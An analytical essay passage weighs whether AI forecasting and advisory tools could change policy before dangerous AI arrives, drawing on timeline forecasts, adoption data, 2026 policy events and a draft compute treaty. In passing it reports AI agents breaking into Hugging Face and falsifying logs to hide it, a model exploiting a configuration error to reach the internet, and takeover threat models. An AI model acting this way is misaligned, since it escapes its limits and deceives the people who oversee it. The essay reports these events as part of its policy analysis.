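where *B* is the time developers need to build it, *D* is the time it needs for diffusion, including the time people take to trust it, *I* is the time institutions then need to act, and *C* is the critical period. If a tool takes 6 months to build, 12 to spread and 18 to change a policy, the critical period has to last more than three years, which is the threshold that the commenter on Soares's post proposed.

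The steps can overlap, since a ministry can try a rough version while developers are still improving it, so the sum of their lengths is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Nobody knows how long the critical period will last either, so the test can only give a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the period will end within three years should give a three-year plan about a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time, even if nothing else goes wrong.

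### How long the critical period may be

Forecasters do not usually predict when an AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. They predict milestones in ability, some of which might come shortly before that point. The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It calls such a system an automated coder. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A forecaster thinks a milestone is as likely to come before the median date as after it.)

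In August the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly and described a simple forecasting method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled the speed of programmers at AI companies, a gain of 1 over unaided work. He expected the gain to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain was doubling every 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

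The group changed its mind much more sharply in November. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They meant a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also saw a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before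 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4 per cent.

Other well-informed people have moved in the same direction. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks AI that improves itself without human help is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). Paul Christiano, who argued in 2022 that partial measures could add up, now sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he told Mother Jones he sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The magazine adds that most people in AI safety still think such dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

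The evidence behind the November forecasts concerns one company, Anthropic, and is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

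Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

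| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
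| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from their definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could be dangerously good at hacking and biology while still mediocre at other work, such as divorce law, so the critical period might end many years before 2047. The AI Futures milestones have the opposite problem, since a company could automate its research and still need years of experiments to reach the next dangerous step.

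The institute's earlier panel underestimated AI progress, and its experts gave their latest forecasts before METR's investigation of Anthropic. Kokotajlo's group assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and it has moved its dates both earlier and later as evidence came in. In August it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. If we give each group some weight, it is quite possible that the critical period ends within two years and also quite possible that it lasts ten.

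### What three years could mean for AI

METR's best-known measurement, the 50 per cent time horizon, gives a sense of how much AI might change while an institution reforms itself. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. (The AI itself is usually several times faster.) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

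METR published a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newspaper accounts of it put the time horizon of recent models, meaning the length of task they can complete, at about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

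The table starts from a 40-hour task and projects three years of growth at three of these doubling times. It assumes a work year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | A 40-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35-fold | 8 months of work |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold | 10 years of work |
| 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,100-fold | 100 years of work |

If a parliament voted to set up an agency when AI could do week-long tasks, and the agency opened three years later, AI might by then be able to do eight-month or ten-year projects. Rules written for the earlier systems could be useless.

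The last row also shows why the table shouldn't be read as a prediction. METR would have trouble finding a coherent task that takes one person a century, let alone timing someone on it. The figures become untestable long before that point.

Time horizons were already difficult to measure in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the four-month rate. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's task set at the time. The November task set was meant to extend that range of reliable measurement.

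The rate may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it was a large part. The 3.6 months reported in November (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days METR gave in January. That may be an early sign of a slowdown, or it may only reflect the different set of tasks. Growth could also become faster if AI is now speeding up AI research.

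METR's older tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of programming that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. Naam compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that the systems managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made to allow for badly specified tasks. Projections from benchmark scores gave task lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI.

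That gap is a little over five doublings. If each takes four months, task length in real work would reach the benchmark's present level in about 21 months, so the gap would only delay the danger. But Naam also finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If he is right about the rate, the critical period could be years longer than Kokotajlo's group expects.

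AI models are also weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness may delay AI that can run a research programme unaided, which would help anyone who needs more time. But it would also delay some of the tools, because an AI that cannot tell a good philosophical argument from a bad one will be a poor adviser on whether a future system is likely to seize power.

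### Building the tool

Building is now the shortest of the three delays for many tools. Short-range forecasting systems already match the best human forecasters, an AI writes half of the notes on X, and the Future of Life Foundation's fellows had twelve weeks to develop an idea into a pilot. A ministry that wanted forecasts about next quarter could buy them today. A more ambitious tool, such as a record of every public figure's reliability, might take a small team six months or a year, mostly because it would have to work out how to score vague statements fairly.

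Nobody can sensibly estimate how long it will take to build AI tools for long-range forecasting and conceptual advice. More programmers would not help much until researchers find a way to check the tools' answers.

### Adoption is fast for people and slow for organisations

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI, less than four years after its launch. American firms have adopted AI more slowly. The share using it rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to answers to the same Census Bureau question cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The share would reach 50 per cent in a little under five years if it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, or in nearly three if it kept growing by the same proportion.

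The two numbers measure different things. A person who asks ChatGPT for one recipe in a week counts as a weekly user, while a firm may have to change its procedures, check its legal position and train its staff before it uses AI. A ministry is like the firm. Its officials may well have ChatGPT on their phones, but a forecast affects policy only when someone puts it in the minister's briefing and the minister is willing to defend a decision based on it.

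Building the tools into an existing product can shorten this delay a great deal. On X, AI-written notes became the majority of notes in only nine months, because X owned the channel and readers did not have to install anything. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give better-calibrated answers, 1.2 billion people would receive them with the next update, without having to adopt a new tool. But OpenAI would have to want the change, and users might not trust the answers more than they did before.

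Trust takes longer when a mistake would be serious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, made this point as part of a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products, which can happen only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their factories around them, which took about 40 years. By 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

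### Does the danger have to spread too?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives reason to doubt both that the tools will spread quickly and that the deadline is short. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. A company would not hand its bank accounts to an untested system, and a hospital would not let one prescribe drugs. If the danger comes from AI that people have put in charge of important things, slow adoption delays the danger as well as the tools. Both *C* and *D* grow, so the tools might still arrive first.

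The catastrophe Yudkowsky describes needs much less adoption than these tools do, because a single developer's system would gain power on its own. The AI-driven hacking incidents of 2026 show on a small scale that a system can do damage where nobody chose to install it. They fall far short of a takeover, which might still require factories, money and human help that a hostile AI could not easily get.

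AI has also spread very quickly within AI companies. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. These self-reports are probably too high, since a twelvefold gain in everybody's work would be hard to reconcile with progress that had only doubled. But AI companies clearly adopt AI faster than ministries do. This gap is especially bad for supporters of the programme, because the research that shortens the critical period benefits from each new model months or years before the people who might regulate it do.

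### How long institutions take to act

Laws have taken anywhere from weeks to decades. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts them, came into force in 1989. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, roughly seven years after the proposal.

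California was quicker, taking 23 months from the first bill to a law in force. A state senator introduced a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, and a lighter version came into force in January 2026.

The fastest laws usually follow a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress took ten weeks to pass a law creating a federal agency for airport security. A frightening but survivable AI accident might provide a similar shock. But a plan to prevent the first irreversible mistake can't count on such an accident happening first, and better public reasoning is supposed to let people act on evidence before a disaster.

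A minister who already has the legal authority to refuse a training run doesn't have to wait for a new law, so almost all the delay is in getting her the right evidence from a source she trusts.

### Small speed-ups and the order of events

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in their paper for Forethought that even a small speed-up could matter if it changes which capability comes first. Software that makes AI systems safe or warns about them is much more useful if it arrives before the systems that need it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies will soon build anything obviously profitable, so outside effort might bring such a tool forward by only weeks or months. Where demand is weaker or the idea is harder to imagine, they think effort could save many months or even years. Forecasts for hedge funds belong to the first group, while a record of whether ministers' predictions came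 true probably belongs to the second.

A calculation with invented inputs illustrates how much a few months might matter. Suppose the critical period is equally likely to end in any month of the next five years, and a tool would come into use partway through that time. Each month saved adds 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the chance that the tool is in time, so saving three months adds 5 points. If the period is instead equally likely to end in any month of the next two years, and the tool would still come into use within those two years, saving three months adds 12.5 points. A small speed-up therefore matters more if the forecast is shorter, as long as the tool can still arrive within the critical period.

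Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge in a note that it is not enough for the tools to arrive before dangerous AI. People need time to build on a new capability. If developers finished a forecasting system only a week before somebody built a dangerous AI, the forecasts would come too late to help.

Several of their proposals would shorten the later delays as well as the first. A collection of bad decisions to learn from, or an agreed way to grade an AI's advice, would help developers build and improve tools. An easier interface or a trusted brand would speed up adoption. Preparing an institution in advance, so that its staff know what they want and what the rules allow, could save months once a good tool exists. Supporters can do most of this without anyone's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires a consensus. But methods for grading advice might also improve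 AI in general, which would bring the danger forward.

### What automated research would and would not speed up

Kokotajlo's group fears its own forecast that AI systems will be able to do AI research, but supporters can take some hope from it, because such systems could also work on fact-checkers and forecasters. Forethought expects that anyone willing to spend enough compute will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly, including the design work and the experiments. With a large enough budget, a philanthropist might then be able to carry out a project that none could staff today.

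Automated research would shorten only the time it takes to build a tool. Suppose a tool would take 12 months to build, 12 to spread and 24 to affect the law, or 48 months in all. Cutting the building time to one month would still leave a total of 37. This is why Forethought expects trust and adoption to become the hard part. Elicit's chief executive similarly said in his October 2025 talk that helping with adoption might be the most important thing his listeners could do.

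Timing is also a problem, because an AI researcher that could build the tools could also build its own successor. In the scenario from the Elicit talk, any tool that had to wait for automated research would have at most a year to gain people's trust and affect their decisions before superintelligence arrived. Developing the tool would also compete for compute with research on more capable AI, inside companies that are racing each other.

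For this reason Forethought wants people to start now on work that cannot be sped up later. Teaching an AI to recognise wise decisions may take thousands of human judgements about which decisions are wise. A group that hopes to automate its own research could start recording its internal discussions, because more computing power later cannot recover conversations that were never recorded. Forethought also wants AI companies, governments and large philanthropists to commit some of their compute to such tools before the acceleration.

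Forecasting would probably gain the most, because anybody can check a forecaster's record, and a good record earns trust. Tools for tracking misinformation might gain less than propagandists do. These tools currently need editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. If compute can replace both, a propagandist with money could build a plausible imitation of such a tool just as quickly.

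### A few hundred people instead of a public

Critics usually picture the slowest route, in which a tool changes public opinion and public opinion changes the law. Supporters can reply that a few hundred people make the decisions that matter most: the heads and boards of the leading AI companies, their safety teams, and senior officials in a few governments. Ten advisers holding two meetings a day each could meet 300 of them in 15 working days. Getting the meetings would be much harder than holding them, but it wouldn't require five years of gradual adoption.

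METR's study of Anthropic shows how fast evidence can spread among people who trust its source. Four researchers took 11 weeks to produce it, and Kokotajlo's group changed its published forecasts within five days. However, people did the study, not an AI tool, and the group was unusually ready to believe them. A sceptic of fast AI progress complained that the report "is missing too much". Still, the case suggests that *D* can shrink from years to days for a small audience if somebody has spent the preceding years earning its trust.

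That condition rules out most new tools. METR had been publishing measurements for years when it went to Anthropic, and a minister would want a similar record from an AI adviser. Supporters who expect a short critical period should therefore put more effort into tools that a few important offices already use than into inventing better ones. They also depend on the officials in those offices staying in their jobs, since an election can remove a minister who has just learned to use the tool.

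### Which forecasts favour which side

The next table applies the timing test to three routes, counting from the end of November 2026. The months are rough guesses. In the second row, the adoption time is about what X's AI notes needed, plus a few months for a more cautious institution. The last figure in the third row comes from California.

| Route | Build | Adopt | Act | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
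| A leader changes one decision, using a tool her office already has | 0 | 3 | 1 | March 2027 |
| A company or ministry adopts a new tool and changes its own rules | 3 | 12 | 6 | August 2028 |
| Better-informed debate leads to a new law | 6 | 18 | 24 | November 2030 |

If the critical period ends in 2027, as it might under the November forecast from Kokotajlo's group, Yudkowsky is right that nearly everything supporters propose would come too late. Only the first route would finish in time, and only in offices that are almost ready now. His original example, a bot that argues with the public, belongs to the third route and would be about three years late.

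With Kokotajlo's April date of mid-2028, the second route would finish slightly too late. A three-month speed-up would be enough to finish it in time, which is the kind of case Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have in mind. Lifland's April date of mid-2030 leaves ample time for companies and ministries to change their own rules, but a new law would still come about five months late. Both men have since adopted earlier dates, though Naam's figures suggest that these may be too early.

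If the period lasts until October 2032, the Metaculus date for a general AI system, there is time for all three routes, with almost two years to spare for the law. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates would leave enough time to try one set of tools, find out that they mislead people, and build another. The objection about speed would then fail, and critics would have to rely on their other claim, that better beliefs would not remove the chips or the rivals.

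Supporters can plan for more than one timeline. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. It criticises both plans that need more time than that and plans with no fallback if AI takes longer. In AI for epistemics, planning for both cases would mean giving the people who could stop a training run in 2027 access to existing forecasters, while keeping some money and people on the slower work of building tools that a whole public could trust.

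The length of the critical period also depends partly on what people decide. Kokotajlo's group assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development, so an early decision to slow it could give slower measures time to take effect. Suppose the period would otherwise end in December 2027, but a warning in March 2027 persuaded the leading developers to hold back for a year. The period would then last until December 2028, and a ministry that changed its rules in August 2028 would be four months early instead of eight months late. The extra year would come only if every developer close to the frontier held back, including those in rival states.

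## Would better understanding restrain chip owners and rival states?

Critics expect the companies and governments that own the chips to keep developing AI even if they understand the danger. To answer them, supporters have to show that mistaken beliefs are a large part of why these companies and governments continue.

### What the public and officials believe

Most Americans already favour caution. In a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent chose rules for AI safety and data security, even if these slowed development, while 9 per cent chose the fastest possible development with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until developers could prove it safe and controllable. In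 the Pew survey of February 2026, 63 per cent thought that AI was advancing too quickly.

The wording of the institute's question may have encouraged agreement, since few people will say they want unsafe AI. But Gallup and Pew do not campaign for limits, and their results point the same way. A tool that made even more Americans worry might therefore change little. The polls do not show how many people would change their vote over AI, and Shulman's hope that well-informed voters could move politicians depends on that number. Someone who wants slower AI development may still vote based on taxes or the price of food.

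Officials used to be harder to persuade. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) explains why companies such as Anthropic, which Amodei runs, once asked governments for so little. They expected AI to transform the world, but its abilities at the time made it look more like a new consumer app. They therefore asked for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. On this account, the main obstacle was that officials didn't believe what was coming, and a trusted forecaster might have helped them see it. The following months offered a rough test of this, because the danger became much easier to see.

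### The record of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They said nobody was slowing down already because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

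That month nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises his plan, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on common limits, with some relief from antitrust law, and governments would seek a wider arrangement that included China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

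The companies then paused or postponed some work for short periods. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It also began barring each new frontier model from research on more capable successors for 14 days, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

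Anthropic lost ground by delaying for six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. But Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress, because it continued its smaller-scale research, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says will make up for some of the lost time.

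Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, 60 to 90 days, before a new model may help develop the next one. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company takes 120 days to get from one model to the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 75 per cent. If AI researchers cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. A fixed wait therefore restrains a fast feedback loop much more than a slow one, as long as every serious competitor has to observe it.

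The US government chose voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to control and monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside evaluator and make a board committee responsible. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027.

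Trump has refused to go much further. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). On 19 November he told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, and he called the technology "almost completely good", though he said its bad elements needed careful management (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

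On 30 November the companies asked for limits again. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that there were still no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed the proposed rules as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot.

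### What the record can show

Company leaders now say publicly that they may lose control of the AI they are building, but they continue to build it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic races towards superintelligence partly to set an example of good conduct, and that its racing gives others a reason to race. Amodei's defence is that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian governments would end up controlling AI. Someone can fully accept the danger and still act on that argument. Commercial pressure is also strong. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, less than two weeks before Amodei asked Congress for limits.

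This is evidence against the simple claim that leaders will stop once they know the risk. It is much weaker evidence about AI for epistemics, because incidents and advocacy drove these events. No forecasting system warned the companies in July, and no fact-checker persuaded them in September. But if a frightening, public and embarrassing AI break-in led only to short pauses and a voluntary accord, a forecast, which is none of those things, might well have achieved less.

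But a forecast could help officials choose a remedy, which an incident cannot do. The July attack caused little tangible damage, and it showed that something had gone wrong but not how to fix it. A good adviser could compare a 14-day wait with a 90-day one, or estimate whether China would respond to an American pause by slowing down. Officials might make better use of such advice after an incident than before one.

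The absence of a law after eleven weeks is also weak evidence. Suppose Congress had a 5 per cent chance of passing one that quickly if disbelief in the danger had been the main obstacle, and a 1 per cent chance if it had not. The absence of a law then favours the second view by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.95. California took almost 20 months to get from its first bill on frontier models to a signed law, so a fairer test would run until 2028.

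The president's stated belief that AI is nearly all good matters more. The people asking him for rules think it may escape human control. The events of 2026 show what happens when company leaders believe in the danger and the head of government largely does not, but they don't show what he would do if he agreed with the company leaders.

### How much hardware the next developer needs

If a US president ordered American companies to stop, chips in other countries could still be used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on hundreds of large computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China had 15 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent is still a great deal of computing power. The study also covered only a fraction of the world's total, and chips in an undeclared data centre would be the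 hardest to find.

Algorithmic progress lets developers do more with those chips. California's law treats a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year, matching a 10²⁶-operation run after two years takes 10²⁶ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it falls sixfold a year, it takes 10²⁶ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The table converts these figures into Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, assuming a 100-day run in which each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

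| When | Yearly progress | Operations needed | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| After two years | threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| After two years | sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| After four years | threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| After four years | sixfold | 7.7 × 10²² | 22 |

At $30,000 each, the 29,000 chips for the first run would cost almost $900 million, and the 800 chips for the second about $24 million. Governments and large companies can afford the first run, while many universities and wealthy individuals could afford the second. An inspector would also have much more trouble finding 800 chips than 29,000.

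Nobody knows the rate of progress precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. After two years, matching a run of 10²⁶ operations could therefore take between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, used benchmark scores instead and gave a central estimate of about sixfold a year, also with wide margins. The last row of the table extends this faster rate over four years, which no evidence can yet support.

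Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important improvements, including the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models, save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Progress for small models has been far slower than earlier estimates implied. If this pattern continues, better methods will help whoever has the most chips, and the weaker and weaker actors Yudkowsky expects to catch up will do so more slowly than the table implies.

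A developer can avoid the cost of training by using a model that someone else has trained. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them after release. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so Amodei's more recent figure of 6 to 12 months for Chinese models suggests a wider gap, although he was not measuring quite the same thing.

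If only the leading companies stopped, their followers might take much longer than 12 months to catch up, and longer still to go further, because they would have less to copy. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers, and sometimes steal from them. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology.

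Governments can also limit access to chips without agreeing about the risk of an AI takeover. On 16 November the United States announced licence requirements for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to preserve the American lead, so it does nothing to slow the leader. It also gives China another reason to make its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy and is probably many years behind in making its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Limits that depend on a few foreign factories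 would be hardest to evade before China catches up.

### Why a government that sees the danger may still race

Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. He was talking about models used in cyberattacks, and his conclusion is at least coherent for that danger. If the threat is what a rival will do with AI, taking it more seriously will make a government want to race harder. Fear of the technology leads to restraint only when leaders think nobody, including their own side, could control it.

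Better information could therefore make a pause either more or less stable. In the earlier example of two leaders who can pause or build, winning was worth 10, a catastrophe was worth −90, and pausing together became stable once the risk of catastrophe passed 10 per cent. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and a leader then learns that superintelligence would be three times as valuable as she thought, so that winning is worth 30 and losing −30. Building while her rival pauses is now worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 90 = 6 to her, more than the 0 she gets from a joint pause. The threshold has risen to 30 / 120, or 25 per cent, so her more accurate beliefs have made the pause unstable. An AI adviser might start a race if it convinced her of AI's power before it convinced her of the risk of losing control.

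The talks between the United States and China show how much agreement current beliefs allow. They agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have been the cause. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that both leaders accepted that AI should remain under human control. After the November summit, Bessent said that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome as minimum guardrails.

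None of these reported terms limits training or the number of chips either side may use. They also require little of leaders who already want a human to command their forces. Even the warning channel requires each government to make its companies report incidents, and both governments to agree on which ones are serious enough to mention. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi Jinping expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

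### What a binding agreement would need

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that sets out what a worldwide halt would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The draft is far more concrete than the pivotal process that Critch described, and it specifies who would do the monitoring and what would happen to countries that refused, both of which Yudkowsky had asked Critch about.

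Members of the coalition would register their AI chips and move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

The limit is 16 chips because, at the rate assumed in the table, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ operations. Someone who hid one small cluster would therefore make slow progress towards a banned model. But the same cluster could finish a run of 10²² operations in about 18 days, so the coalition would have trouble enforcing its supervision of the smaller runs.

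If research continued, better algorithms would weaken the limit on training. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ after 4.2 years. If it grew sixfold each year, this would take 2.6 years. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the most difficult part of the draft, because satellites can't detect new ideas about training the way they can detect a chip factory. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and governments would have to stop scientists from doing work that looks much like ordinary computer science.

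A state that broke the rules, or refused to join and carried on, could face trade sanctions and eventually sabotage or military force. The authors believe the agreement would have been technically able to prevent superintelligence if states had adopted it at the time, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They admit that the political will for it did not exist. It still does not exist a year later, and the American president opposes any international regulation of AI.

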